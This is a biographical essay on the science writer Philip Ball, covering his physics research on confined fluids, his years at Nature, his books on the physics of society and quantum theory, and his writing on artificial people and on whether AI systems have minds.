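# Philip Ball: from Nature editor to writer on minds and AI

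## Training in chemistry and physics, and the years at Nature (1962 to 2009)

Philip Ball (born 1962) is a British science writer who trained as a chemist and a theoretical physicist, joined the journal Nature as an editor in 1988, and has written about thirty books. Readers who follow artificial intelligence are most likely to know him for his essays on chatbots such as ChatGPT and for *The Book of Minds* (2022), in which he considers machines alongside humans, other animals and hypothetical aliens. He said in *Philip Ball in Conversation with Samuel Loncar* that the book grew out of some AI research he had first meant to write up as an article.

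### From a school laboratory to Bristol

The fullest account of Ball's early career is the speech Professor Kathy Sykes gave when presenting him for an honorary doctorate at the University of Bristol in July 2009. The speech, *Dr Philip Charles Ball* (Sykes, 2009), was meant to praise him and relied a good deal on his own memories. Sykes also gathered the views of his old supervisor, fellow students and colleagues at Nature, and she gave dates.

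Ball went to Carisbrooke High School, a comprehensive on the Isle of Wight. The chemistry teacher let pupils spend their lunch hours in the laboratory, trying to make their own compounds while sixth-formers supervised. They all tried to make TNT and failed. Ball says those lunch hours gave him a taste of doing science and helped him decide to take chemistry further.

Ball read chemistry at Oxford, where he did well academically but, by his own account, only just survived socially. He then spent two years touring with a rock band, Abandoned City, which played on Radio 1 but made no money. Still broke, he hitch-hiked to Bristol in a lorry to meet Bob Evans, a theoretical physicist who might supervise his PhD, and slept that night in a circus tent with a family of clowns.

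Evans took him on. The work was theoretical, and Ball worked nine to five, which is unusual for a doctoral student. In the evenings he played keyboards in a Blues Brothers tribute band. One of his fellow students was Jon Keating, a mathematical physicist who later became a professor at Bristol. Ball thought Keating and one or two others were so clearly brilliant that he could stop asking whether he was the cleverest person in the room. That question had bothered him at Oxford, and he called it a "great relief" to be free of it.

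### Fluids in narrow spaces

His thesis was about how the thermodynamics of a fluid (the relations between its temperature, pressure and energy) changes when the fluid is inside a pore or against a wall. The subject belongs to statistical physics, which derives the behaviour of matter in bulk from the average behaviour of its many particles.

Much of statistical physics concerns phase transitions, such as freezing or boiling, in which the state of a whole system changes abruptly when a condition such as temperature or density passes a threshold. At ordinary pressure, water is a liquid at 99°C and a vapour at 101°C, with no intermediate state. Its molecules and the attraction between them stay the same, but their collective behaviour changes. Physicists call a transition "first order" when a quantity such as density jumps in this way. The jump between liquid and vapour shrinks as the temperature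 rises and vanishes at the critical temperature, about 374°C for water. Above that temperature, a gas under increasing pressure gets denser smoothly and never condenses.

Confinement moves the threshold. A vapour too thin to condense in an open room may still condense inside a narrow pore, an effect known as capillary condensation. The classical estimate of when this happens bears the name of Lord Kelvin, the nineteenth-century physicist. If the liquid wets the wall of a cylindrical pore, its surface curves inwards like a bowl. Surface tension along that curve pulls on the liquid, and the pressure in the liquid drops below the pressure of the vapour by 2γ/r. Molecules then escape from the liquid less readily, so a thinner vapour is enough to balance the evaporation. Written out, the balance is

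ln(p/p_sat) = −2γV/(rRT)

where p is the vapour pressure at which the pore fills, p_sat is the usual vapour pressure (the pressure at which vapour condenses on a flat surface of the same liquid at the same temperature), γ is the surface tension, V is the volume of one mole of the liquid, r is the radius of the pore, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature.

At 25°C, water condenses in a pore with a radius of 5 nanometres at about 81% of its usual vapour pressure. The surface tension (γ) is about 0.072 newtons per metre and the molar volume (V) is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ cubic metres, so 2γV is 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. Dividing this by rRT, which is 5 × 10⁻⁹ × 8.314 × 298, or 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, gives 0.21, and the exponential of −0.21 is 0.81. In a pore ten times wider, water condenses at 98% of its usual vapour pressure.

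At a radius of 1 nanometre the same formula gives 35%, but it starts to become unreliable here because the pore is only about seven water molecules across. Kelvin's argument treats the liquid as a smooth substance with the same density and surface tension as a large volume of it, and leaves out the film of molecules that clings to the wall before the pore fills.

Ball worked with Evans on this smaller scale. In *The density profile of a confined fluid*, Ball and Evans (1987) checked density functional theory against computer simulations of a fluid in a confined space. The method starts from a formula for the free energy of a fluid whose density can vary from point to point, then looks for the densities that minimise this energy. The theorist does not have to assume in advance where the liquid stops and the vapour begins.

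The pair's longer paper, *Structure and adsorption at gas–solid interfaces* (1988), applied a version of the theory to a gas beside a strongly attractive wall. Molecules take up space and pack together, so the density near the wall rises and falls in layers instead of fading evenly. Ball and Evans found that at low temperatures, roughly 0.5 to 0.6 of the critical temperature, the amount of fluid on the wall could grow in sudden jumps as the pressure rose, adding one dense layer each time. Each jump was a separate first-order phase transition, and each layer had its own critical temperature, above which it built up smoothly.

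Physicists already knew of such jumps from the lattice gas, a simpler model in which molecules can sit only at the points of a grid. Ball and Evans found the layers without using a grid, which suggests that the grid itself was not producing them. They still expected the details to differ between the two models, because the lattice gas exaggerates the repulsion between molecules that touch.

In cylindrical pores the jumps came at lower pressures than on an open wall, and the series of layers was cut short when the whole pore filled with liquid, which is the event that Kelvin's equation describes. The classical estimate gives only the pressure at which the pore fills, whereas Ball and Evans found that a layer formed first, perhaps followed by another, before the pore suddenly filled. A step in measurements of how much gas a porous solid takes up may therefore mark a new layer rather than the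 filling of a pore, which matters to anyone using those measurements to work out pore size. The calculation had its own idealisations, chiefly a perfectly smooth wall, so it did not give a corrected percentage for water in real rock or glass. Two years later Evans and Parry (1990) reviewed the wider field in *Liquids at interfaces* and counted layering among the phase transitions that fluids undergo at surfaces under conditions where the bulk fluid undergoes none.

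Ball was productive in research but did not want to continue. Sykes reported that he thought a future in research would mean plodding, and knowing more and more about less and less. He had also loved writing up his thesis, which few doctoral students do. In the Advice to Writers interview *Philip Ball*, he recalled that he had written since childhood but had not considered a writing career until his mid-twenties. People who showed an aptitude for science were supposed to become scientists. He attributed the opening at Nature to pure good fortune.

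### The editor's desk

Nature is a weekly journal, based in London, that publishes research from every field of science. Ball told Nautilus that when he arrived it was a single magazine with a small office, not yet a publishing empire. Sykes gave the staff as four, but she probably meant the editors for the physical sciences, since the journal also had people handling biology and production. Ball handled papers on physics, chemistry, mathematics, the oceans, the atmosphere and biomaterials, and he covered astronomy when the colleague responsible for it was away.

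An editor at Nature judged whether a manuscript deserved a closer look, found referees (outside specialists who assess a paper before publication) and weighed their reports. If the journal accepted the paper, the same editor worked on its structure and sentences, and sometimes laid out the page by hand with scissors and glue. The long hours were a shock after Bristol. Ball also learned science writing at Nature, "in a very messy way", as he told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Philip Ball on the Interplay of Science, Society, and the Quest* (Conversations with Tyler, 2024).

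The editor-in-chief was John Maddox, a former physics lecturer and newspaper journalist who ran Nature from 1966 to 1973 and again from 1980 to 1995. His successor, Philip Campbell, had edited the physical sciences under him until 1988. In *Maddox by His Successor*, Campbell (2009) credited Maddox with bringing systematic peer review to a journal that had relied on personal recommendation. By the 1980s the specialist editors made most decisions on papers. Maddox mostly left them to it, which helped because manuscripts he took a close interest in could be delayed for a long time. He worried that referees and his own staff were too timid, and he occasionally overrode them. He also disregarded the review process to publish the cosmological ideas of Fred Hoyle, an astronomer whose unconventional streak he admired.

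Ball joined just after the most notorious of these episodes had begun. In June 1988 Nature published a paper by the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste, whose team had diluted an antibody until no molecules of it should have remained and still saw an effect on human blood cells. The result seemed to support homeopathy. In *Remembering the memory*, an insider's account, Ball (2013) wrote that Maddox sent the paper for review rather against his staff's wishes, that the referees could find no obvious flaw, and that laboratories in Canada, Italy and Israel repeated the experiments. Maddox published the paper, then travelled to Benveniste's laboratory with a specialist in scientific fraud and the stage magician James Randi. They had the team run the tests double-blind, so that nobody involved knew which samples held the antibody, and the effect at high dilution disappeared.

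With hindsight, Campbell thought he might have brought in the conjuror before publication rather than after. Ball talked to Benveniste shortly before Benveniste died in 2004, and was convinced that he was sincere. But Ball thought Benveniste's method was at fault, because he followed a strange result with more results in increasingly complicated organisms, when he should have looked for the source of the anomaly in a simpler system. Ball concluded that anyone with a truly weird finding should begin by doing their best to prove it wrong.

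Nature handled many of the leading early climate papers while concern about global warming was still developing, and Ball watched the researchers take great care not to sound alarmist or claim more than their data allowed. When Cowen asked him in 2024 whether scientists had been too cautious, Ball said he thought the caution had been right, and that it is why people can now say with such confidence that the climate is changing and that humans are the main cause. He granted that it may also have delayed the alarm, and he did not claim to know how to resolve that conflict.

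This is a large concession, because decades of further measurements would have strengthened the case however the first papers were worded, and lost time is hard to recover. Still, Ball was describing what he had seen first-hand at Nature, where the editor, Maddox, distrusted environmental alarm. Campbell recalled that Maddox campaigned against the way the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, formed a consensus. Maddox would have been sceptical of a climate paper that overstated its findings.

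### Leaving by stages

Campbell became editor-in-chief in 1995, and Ball began to reduce his work at Nature early in Campbell's tenure. According to Sykes, Ball worked full time from 1988 to 1996. By then he had written his first book, getting up at five to work on it before the office, and he wanted to write more. He persuaded Nature to let him edit three days a week, and in 2000 he cut this to one. On 14 July 2009, Sykes told her audience that Ball had switched to purely freelance work for the journal "just a month ago".

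Ball later gave Nautilus a shorter version, in which his part-time job shrank until he decided to go completely freelance "around the turn of the millennium". The dated evidence supports 2009, since Sykes was speaking within weeks of the event and Ball more than a decade after it. Chemistry World's contributor profile, *Philip Ball*, also has him at Nature for over twenty years, first as an editor for physical sciences and then as a consultant editor; a departure in 2000 would make it twelve. He may well have been thinking of the move to one day a week, which left most of his working time for writing. A 2009 departure means he was still on the journal's staff when *Critical Mass*, his book on physics and society, came out in 2004.

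## Books, columns and prizes as a freelance writer (1994 to 2026)

Ball's first book, *Designing the Molecular World* (1994), introduced general readers to recent chemistry, including molecules that assemble themselves into larger structures. In *The Self-Made Tapestry* (1998) he explained how natural patterns such as zebra stripes and snowflakes form. *H2O* (1999) was a biography of water, and *Bright Earth* (2001) traced how new pigments, from ancient Egypt to modern synthetic chemistry, changed artists' use of colour. In these books Ball explores order that arises without a designer, and he treats science as part of the same history as art and belief. In the interview *Science as a Human Story*, he told Samuel Loncar that writing books like *H2O* showed him how far old cultural beliefs shape questions that look purely scientific.

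### *Critical Mass* and the physics of society

Ball combined both interests in *Critical Mass* (2004). In the early 2000s he saw researchers applying statistical physics, his old subject, to traffic, markets and elections. He was lecturing on this work by 2001, and the book ran to about 650 pages. It opens with Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who tried to derive a system of government from a mechanical account of human nature.

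The thesis is that large groups of people often show regularities like those of large numbers of particles, and that these regularities may depend very little on what any one person is thinking. Ball calls this field the physics of society. He summarised the argument in *Utopia theory*, an October 2003 article in Physics World. Physicists had found that very different systems, such as magnets and fluids, share some identical behaviour, which they call universality. This behaviour depends on features such as whether the system has two dimensions or three and whether its parts affect each other at short or long range, but not on whether a fluid is argon or carbon dioxide. Ball argued that such details may not matter in crowds either.

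He also thought that social theorists had neglected interaction. Early theories of gases ignored the forces between molecules and so could not explain why a gas condenses. The Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals added those forces, and the theory then predicted phase transitions. In the same way, anyone who studies people individually and adds up the results will miss what arises when people respond to one another.

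Motorway traffic is the clearest example. Three quantities describe it: density (cars per kilometre), speed, and flow (cars passing a point each hour). They are related by

flow = density × speed

A road with 20 cars per kilometre, all travelling at 100 km/h, carries 2,000 cars an hour. If the traffic bunches up to 60 cars per kilometre and slows to 20 km/h, the flow falls by 40%, to 1,200 cars an hour.

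This arithmetic would allow speed to fall gradually as the road fills, but speed often falls suddenly, as in a phase transition. Ball (2004), in *The Physical Modelling of Human Social Systems*, reviewed computer models and road measurements that point to a threshold density. Below the threshold, drivers hardly affect one another and flow rises in proportion to density. Above it, density rises sharply and flow collapses. As with boiling water, the parts have not changed, and drivers still want to keep to their preferred speed without hitting the car in front. Ball compared the change to freezing.

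Traffic can also be metastable, meaning that it stays in one state past the point where it would normally change, until something disturbs it. Very pure water can remain liquid below 0°C until a speck of dust gives ice something to form around. In the same way, cars can keep moving freely above the threshold density until one driver brakes sharply and the drivers behind react, producing a "phantom" jam with no accident or roadworks to explain it. Two roads with the same number of cars per kilometre can therefore be in different states, depending on what happened a few minutes earlier.

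These jams usually travel against the traffic. In the example above, 2,000 cars an hour enter the stretch of road and only 1,200 leave it, so 800 accumulate every hour. Each kilometre of jam holds 40 more cars than a kilometre of free-flowing road, so the back of the jam moves backwards at 800 ÷ 40, or 20 km/h.

Judging from its reviews, *Critical Mass* makes the same comparison. In the Independent on Sunday, Harkin described Ball's line of cars as a fairly stable body that one driver's random movement can tip into congestion, much as steam abruptly condenses. Jonathon Keats noted the parallel with supercooled liquids in The Christian Science Monitor's *Equations for traffic and marriage* (2004).

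Real traffic is more complicated. Some researchers think there is a third state, in which dense traffic keeps moving because drivers match speeds, while others think that junctions and bottlenecks cause it. One group found that drivers' wish for a smooth journey could help to sustain this state. That is a problem for the idea that drivers' psychology averages out, and Ball acknowledged that simplicity "is not always a virtue" in these models. The work still had practical uses. In some simulations, jams in heavy traffic disappeared when just 20% of the cars had automated systems that responded to the flow better than human drivers do.

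Ball's other examples are further from physics. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a grid of people in two colours, who each move if more than a third of their neighbours are the other colour. They soon end up in separate districts, so a sharply segregated city does not prove that its residents are extremely prejudiced.

Michael Campbell and Paul Ormerod modelled crime by dividing a population into people who would never offend, active criminals, and people either group could sway. Over a wide range of conditions, their model had two possible states, high crime and low crime. Harsher punishment made little difference over most of the range, but at a certain point it tipped the whole society from one state to the other. Ball concluded that the evidence for tough sentencing and the evidence against it could both be sound, and that politicians should be wary of claiming that one remedy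 always works. He called the model very crude and valued it for showing a mechanism, not as a forecast.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod and colleagues estimated how strongly 17 countries attracted or repelled one another before the Second World War. Using conditions in 1936, they found two stable ways of dividing the countries into camps. One matched the Allied and Axis powers except for Portugal and Poland. The other set most of Europe against the Soviet Union, and it disappeared when the team used conditions from 1938. There are more than 65,000 ways to divide 17 countries into two camps, so getting 15 of them right is unlikely to be luck. But the researchers already knew how the war had turned out when they decided which rivalries to count.

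### Whether people behave like particles

Ball argued in Physics World that people's choices are often very limited, in reply to the objection that people, unlike atoms, can choose. Drivers on a motorway follow one another at much the same speed, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack free will. Voters choose only from the names on the ballot paper. On this view, a model implies only that people have few options and that their neighbours influence which one they take.

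This is a good answer for motorways, where drivers can do little except speed up, slow down or change lanes. It is weaker for crime or marriage, where the modeller must first decide what the options are and how much neighbours matter. People can also learn about a model and change their behaviour, which molecules cannot do. Ball partly recognised this difficulty when he endorsed the economist Herbert Simon's view that the social sciences are the hardest sciences, with rules that can change.

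Ball was also careful about politics, writing that a physics of society cannot determine how things should be, although it may show the consequences of particular choices. He did not see the field as an invasion by physicists. In the abstract of a 2001 talk, posted on his *Physics of Society* page, he pointed out that statistics began with counts of births, deaths, crimes and marriages, and that those social statistics helped guide James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann to their theory of gases.

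Reviewers disagreed about how far the argument went. In Physics World, *Searching for a theory of society* (2004) agreed with Ball and highly recommended the book; its reviewer had also written about collective behaviour. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called it "generally persuasive" in Nature, though Ball was still on the journal's staff. Harkin admired the writing but thought society has its own logic, for which physics can only be an inspiration. He also found the project too timid, a "science of signposting" that could nudge crowds along but offered little insight into larger forces. Keats worried that Ball's hope of fitting social structures to the way things are would mean giving up on our dreams.

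Gribbin (2004), reviewing *Critical Mass* in the Independent, liked the section on crime but found the book far too long, and advised readers to buy *The Self-Made Tapestry* instead. He added that a physics of society would be more useful if it could make predictions. This last criticism is probably the most serious, because it is easy to find an analogy that fits past events. It applies least to the traffic work, because cars are easy to count and engineers in Germany and the United States were already using such models to simulate motorways in real time.

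Disarmament Insight's *New podcast physics of social behaviour* (2007) credited Ball's book *Critical Mass* with inspiring research on a "physics of diplomacy" and on the demand for small arms. Ball spoke at the group's workshop for diplomats near Geneva that September.

### Physicists under Hitler, quantum theory and Niels Bohr

Counts of Ball's books vary. Loncar's 2022 interview gives "over 25", while Conversations with Tyler gives both "over 30" and "about 30", and Cowen said he and Ball had both lost count. New titles account for some of the difference, and reissues may account for more, since two of Ball's short introductions to chemistry were republished under new names and *The Self-Made Tapestry* became three volumes. His subjects have included Chartres Cathedral, the psychology of music and water in Chinese history, but he has returned several times to twentieth-century physics.

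*Serving the Reich* is about how physicists in Germany responded to the Nazi regime. Ball told Cowen that very few actively sympathised with the party, but that on the whole they did what the regime wanted and offered no effective opposition. Some, notably Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, held that science belonged to a purer sphere than politics. Ball believes this attitude has not entirely gone. He wants scientific institutions to be ready for political pressure, so that individuals do not have to rely on their consciences alone.

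In *Beyond Weird* (2018), Ball tried to explain quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and energy at the scale of atoms, without appealing to weirdness. He argued that many of the usual metaphors for the theory are misleading or wrong. He summed up his view in Highfield (2026), *A Minute With ... Philip Ball, author of The Man Who Broke Reality*, by saying that the familiar world is how quantum mechanics looks "when you're six feet tall".

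That book led to his biography of the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, *The Man Who Broke Reality*, which Hachette UK published on 8 October 2026. The University of Chicago Press scheduled the American edition for December. Bohr did more than anyone else to shape the Copenhagen interpretation, in which quantum mechanics covers what people can say about measurement results but does not describe what a particle does between measurements. In the American Institute of Physics's *Q&A* (2026), Ball said critics often attack a simplified version of this view. He thinks Bohr's own version was subtler and more radical, although he does not think it fully settles what quantum mechanics means.

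Ball told Highfield that Bohr had fairly won his long argument with Einstein. Experiments have ruled out the sort of theory Einstein hoped for, in which particles have definite properties all along and no influence travels faster than light. But they do not show that the Copenhagen interpretation is right, because rivals such as the many-worlds interpretation predict the same results.

For *The Man Who Broke Reality*, Ball drew heavily on recorded interviews with Bohr, his wife Margrethe and his colleagues. Owens (2026), in *Reconstructing Niels Bohr*, counted some 50 citations to the American Institute of Physics's collection. The early reception was warm. Little, Brown's page for the book, which as publicity selects favourable comments, lists it as a book of the year for both the Financial Times and the bookseller Waterstones, and quotes the novelist John Banville calling it "comprehensive,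 authoritative and shrewd". Baggini (2026), reviewing it in the Literary Review, was more measured, but the book made him readier to accept that Bohr was the most profound of the great physicists of the atomic age.

### Columns, radio and editing

According to Physics World's 2026 profile, Ball writes regularly for Nature, Physics World, Chemistry World, the Times Literary Supplement and the Guardian. So of his columns, the one in Chemistry World, the Royal Society of Chemistry's magazine, has the best evidence of still running. His pieces there have covered Roman concrete, the chance of life outside the habitable zone, and the 150th anniversary of van der Waals's thesis on liquids and gases.

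Ball's own *Biography* page also lists him as a columnist for the journal Nature Materials and the Italian magazine Sapere, and as a contributing editor of Prospect, a British magazine of politics and ideas. The page is undated but includes an award from 2023, so he probably still held those posts then, but he may not now. He has also written for The New World, a British weekly formerly called The New European.

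He has presented *Science Stories*, a BBC Radio 4 series about episodes from the history of science. In 2022 he was contributing editor for science at the Marginalia Review of Books, which Loncar edits.

### Choosing a subject, and the duty to complicate

Many science writers specialise once a subject brings them success, but Ball did not do so after *Critical Mass*. He told Cowen that he would rather spend the two or three years a book takes learning about something new. Even when a subject interests him, he waits until he sees a story in it that he has not seen anyone tell. With the Gothic cathedrals, it was the link between how people built them and a new medieval view of the cosmos.

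He gives new writers similar advice: train in science journalism, read widely, do not expect to get rich, and have something to say. Translating a difficult field into plain English is not enough for a book. He told Loncar that he has written some books almost in spite of himself, because the story general readers were hearing was out of date and someone needed to change it.

Ball received the Royal Society's Wilkins-Bernal-Medawar Medal for 2022 and gave the accompanying lecture, "Remaking Ourselves", in May 2023. He said science writers "have a duty not just to illuminate but also sometimes to complicate", by which he meant pushing back against simplistic narratives. Progress Educational Trust's review of the lecture reported that he wanted science communicators to be "interpreters and contextualisers" as well as translators.

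His example was human genome editing, and the simplistic narrative was that a person's DNA defines who they are. Some of the support for this idea came from skin grafts, because the body rejects a stranger's skin and genes help to determine the immune system that rejects it. Ball pointed out that an early embryo readily accepts grafts even though its DNA is already in place, so the body must acquire some of its ability to tell self from other as it develops. He also discussed chimeras, individuals whose bodies contain cells with two different genomes but who do not have two selves.

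The reviewer wondered why anyone would define the self by the immune system any more than by fingerprints. That is a fair objection, but more to the idea Ball was criticising than to Ball. She also noticed that he rarely gave his own opinion and offered no method for answering the many questions he raised.

This reticence seems to conflict with his rule that a book needs a thesis, but his thesis is often that the usual story is too simple, so he can argue a case and still leave a good deal open. Even *Critical Mass*, which models people as particles, used its simple model of crime to complicate a political slogan. The approach is less satisfying for readers who have a decision to make, such as whether to use genome editing, and want to know which considerations Ball thinks matter most.

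### Prizes

| Year | Prize | Awarded by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Aventis Prize for Science Books | Royal Society and Aventis Foundation | *Critical Mass* |
| 2006 | Grady-Stack Award | American Chemical Society | Interpreting chemistry for the public |
| 2009 | Honorary Doctor of Letters | University of Bristol | His career as a science writer |
| 2018 | Book of the Year | Physics World | *Beyond Weird* |
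| 2019 | Kelvin Medal and Prize | Institute of Physics | Communicating physics |
| 2022 | Wilkins-Bernal-Medawar Medal | Royal Society | Sharing the social, cultural and historical context of science |
| 2022 | Best opinion piece | Association of British Science Writers | "Should scientists run the country?", in the Guardian |
| 2022 | Award for myth and fantasy scholarship | Mythopoeic Society | *The Modern Myths* |
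| 2023 | Special award | Complex Systems Society | Contributing to the field through activity in society |

The Aventis, the Royal Society's science book prize under an earlier sponsor, came with £10,000, according to Weekly Worker's *Absorbing science* (2005). Ball told Loncar that the success of *Critical Mass* persuaded him to take the philosophy and history behind scientific ideas seriously. The Royal Society later gave him its medal for work of that kind.

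Physics World, which belongs to the Institute of Physics, confirms both its own award and the Kelvin Medal, and Sykes's speech confirms the Bristol degree. The evidence for the science writers' and complex systems awards is Ball's own list. Chemistry World also reports that Ball received an honorary degree from Union College in New York and that *Serving the Reich* made the shortlist for the Royal Society's book prize in 2014.

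## From artificial people to The Book of Minds (2011 to 2022)

Ball came to write about minds through writing about bodies. *Unnatural* (2011) is a history of the idea of making people and the disgust it usually provokes. He coined the word "anthropoeia" for the practice, which includes everything from alchemists' recipes to test-tube babies.

### The missing soul

In an essay for New Humanist (2011), Ball made the argument using the case of Robert Edwards, who won a Nobel Prize for pioneering in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Edwards complained that science-fiction horrors had coloured the public's view of his work. Ball sympathised, but thought Edwards had not realised how old those horrors were. In 1969, Edwards and his colleague Patrick Steptoe reported that they had fertilised a human egg in the laboratory. They had made a microscopic ball of cells, but people imagined a baby in a jar because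 alchemists had been drawing people in jars for centuries.

Alchemists supposedly made their artificial person, the homunculus, by fermenting human sperm in a sealed vessel. Medieval critics worried less about the maker's arrogance than about the quality of what he made. They thought alchemical gold was inferior to natural gold and, by the same reasoning, that an artificial man would lack a soul. They also objected that either the alchemist was forcing God to supply a soul, or the creature was free of original sin and did not need Christ.

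Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* made arrogance central to the story of making people. Stage versions, and then James Whale's 1931 film, turned her eloquent creature into a clumsy brute. Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.* moved the making of people into a factory, where the robots were made of flesh and blood, not metal. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state controlled it.

The doubt about souls survived in secular form. In a poll for Life magazine in the early days of IVF research, 39% of women and 45% of men doubted that a test-tube child would feel love for its family. By 2011 more than four million such children had been born, and most people outside the Vatican considered IVF unremarkable. Ball wanted to keep the myths as a way of expressing hopes and fears, but he objected to people treating them as forecasts. *Brave New World*, for instance, warns about dictators, but he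 thought abuse of reproductive technology was more likely to come from the free market.

Kohn (2011), reviewing *Unnatural* in the Independent, admired the book's range but found Ball too ready to assume that later techniques would become as ordinary as IVF. Adults might feel differently about a young clone of themselves than about a child with half their genes. Kohn has a point, since the history of IVF shows only that people were wrong to fear IVF.

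### A brain grown from an arm

Six years later Ball supplied tissue for an experiment of this kind. In July 2017, at University College London, the neuroscientist Ross Paterson numbed Ball's upper arm and cut out a small plug of flesh. The sample was for Brains in a Dish, part of a two-year dementia project funded by the Wellcome Trust. Selina Wray, who studies the genetics of Alzheimer's disease, and her doctoral student Christopher Lovejoy grew the tissue.

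Ball described the process in *Why I'm growing a second brain* (Prospect, 2018). Wray and Lovejoy first let the fibroblasts, the cells that make connective tissue, multiply in dishes of nutrient. A fibroblast has the same DNA as a brain cell, but different genes are active. To change which genes were active, the researchers used gentle electric fields to open temporary holes in the cell membranes and inserted extra genes for transcription factors, the proteins that turn other genes on and off. Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University had discovered that just four such genes could return a mature cell to a state like that of an early embryo, from which it can become any tissue.

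Shortly before Christmas, Ball looked through the microscope and saw dense clumps of these stem cells where there had been long streamers of fibroblasts. Turning them into neurons was easier. Lovejoy only had to change the nutrient, because stem cells in a dish tend to become neurons anyway, as Ball explained in an article that the Taipei Times (2018) reprinted that April. The neurons then organised themselves into something like a brain, about the size of a small pea. Without a surrounding body to guide its growth, such tissue develops the wrong shape. A real embryo grows one neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, but these "mini-brains" grow several at random.

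Wray wanted to grow the same tissue from people with an inherited risk of dementia and watch two proteins, tau and amyloid beta, go wrong as the neurons developed. Ball's cells might serve as a healthy comparison.

The experience left Ball less sure where a person begins and ends. If a skin cell can in principle go back to something like an embryo, the fertilised egg is a less obvious starting point. He settled on the idea of a "meta-me", meaning all the tissues that could ever come from the fertilised egg he grew from, with himself as one expression of it. He did not think the genome answered the question, since the same genes had made both an arm and a rudimentary brain, and a genome does not hold enough information to specify a brain's connections. He did not regard that brain as a second self either, because it had none of his memories or character.

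His page for the resulting book, *How To Grow A Human* (Ball, 2019), describes a conception of personhood anchored in "the flesh and blood of the body" rather than in a sequence of genes or a pattern of neural activity. That fits his indifference to the pea's fate only if "the body" means the whole organism and its history. Ball had ended the Prospect essay with a harder case, asking whether there would be anyone in a full-sized brain if someone could grow one in a dish.

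### Why *Frankenstein* lasts

Ball returned to the stories in *The Modern Myths* (2021). He had complained in *Unnatural* about the effect of *Frankenstein* on public debate, and now he asked why people keep retelling it. He picked seven modern myths: Robinson Crusoe, Frankenstein, Jekyll and Hyde, Dracula, the Martian invasion in *The War of the Worlds*, Sherlock Holmes and Batman.

Durant (2023), in *Review of The Modern Myths*, describes Ball's theory that each modern myth has a simple kernel from which people can keep making new versions, whatever the original author intended. The kernel of *Frankenstein* is the fear that badly applied knowledge will create something too big to control. Later writers applied it to rampaging robots and disobedient computers. These stories have no settled moral, so each generation can use them to express its own anxieties.

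Durant liked the seven case studies, though he wondered why none of the figures was female. He found the general theory thin, with barely ten pages on what makes storytelling mythic. This matters if the theory is meant to explain why these stories lasted and others did not, because almost any popular story has a kernel if someone looks for one. It matters less for Ball's practical point that a story people already know affects how they see a new machine.

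### Sloman's space of possible minds

By then Ball had been writing about AI for several years. In July 2015 BBC Future published his article *The truth about the Turing Test* (Ball, 2015), on Alan Turing's proposal that a machine should count as thinking if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. Ball expected passing the test to be a milestone, though not necessarily the turning point depicted in science fiction. In *Android dreams* (Prospect, March 2020), he reviewed books by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis and by Melanie Mitchell, all AI researchers who doubted how much current systems understood.

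*The Book of Minds* followed in 2022. In July that year, Ball told the science writer Brian Clegg that debates about AI and animal sentience had shown how little anyone knew about minds unlike our own, "and how urgently we need to know them better". Researchers in robotics, child psychology and animal behaviour had begun talking to one another, and he wanted to bring their work together.

Ball took his framework from a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Aaron Sloman, "The structure of the space of possible minds". Sloman pointed out that minds differ between adults and infants, between cultures, between humans and mice, and between all of these and machines. He proposed a space with many dimensions, in which the human mind is one region. He did not think minds could be arranged along a single line from less to more intelligent, or that one major boundary divided things with minds from things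 without.

AI researchers had already taken up the phrase. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, a 2018 talk for Edge, Murray Shanahan imagined a machine that was aware of its surroundings but felt no emotion and could not suffer. Such a machine could not be placed on a single scale of mind, where having more of one mental capacity means having more of them all.

Ball's working definition of a mind came from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. On this definition, a thing has a mind only if there is "something it is like to be that entity". TechTalks' *Do machines have minds?* (2022), a review that quotes *The Book of Minds* extensively, lists five dimensions on which Ball compares minds: experience, agency, intelligence, consciousness and intentionality. In his own summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, he suggested a slightly different set that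 included memory and purpose, and admitted that nobody yet knows what the dimensions are.

### A chess program, an octopus and a person

The dimensions include intelligence, experience and agency. Ball treats intelligence as the amount of information processing between a stimulus and a response, experience as the amount of inner life, and agency as the capacity to act on the surroundings in pursuit of one's own goals.

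| Dimension | Chess program | Octopus | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Beats anyone, but only at chess | Solves particular problems, rarely carries the skill over to new ones | Calculates slowly, generalises widely |
| Experience | None, in Ball's view | Probably some | Rich |
| Agency | Little: its builders set the goal | Acts to survive and reproduce | Also pursues aims far from survival, such as art |
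| Memory | Exact, for whatever it stores | Can recognise its keeper | Reuses memories to imagine possible futures |

Ball thought early AI researchers had treated chess as the highest expression of the human mind. The program ranks first in chess ability and the octopus last, but the program ranks last in experience. Improving the program's chess doesn't make it more like a person. Combining the two rankings would require deciding how much chess ability counts relative to inner life, and there is no agreed way to do that.

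The table also shows how rough the method is. The octopus's experience is inferred from its behaviour and nervous system. Agency and purpose overlap so much that they may not be separate dimensions.

The octopus is also useful for thinking about aliens, because its evolutionary line split from ours so long ago. Ball argues that a creature forms its concepts around what it can sense and do. He therefore thinks aliens may not share our mathematics and physics, though people searching for extraterrestrial intelligence tend to assume they will.

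### The machines of 2022

When Ball wrote the book, the best-known AI systems included AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, and GPT-3, a language model that came before ChatGPT. He concluded that "every robot and computer ever built (on this planet) is mindless". He felt uneasy about saying so, because in earlier chapters he had deplored people who were just as confident that animals were mindless.

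According to TechTalks, he added the caveats that a mind might one day arise in something other than living tissue and that nobody fully understood how the AI of the time worked. He suggested thinking of these systems as "proto-minds", comparable to the nervous systems of very early animals, and treating them as minds for study but not for moral purposes.

Ball used the map to make the same judgement in an extract from *The Book of Minds* (Ball, 2022) that a blog posted in June 2022. He wrote that computers were advancing rapidly towards intelligence but not along the experience axis, so they were heading "not towards us but somewhere else entirely". He repeated an expert's joke that expecting bigger and faster circuits to become conscious is like expecting an aeroplane to lay an egg if it flies fast enough.

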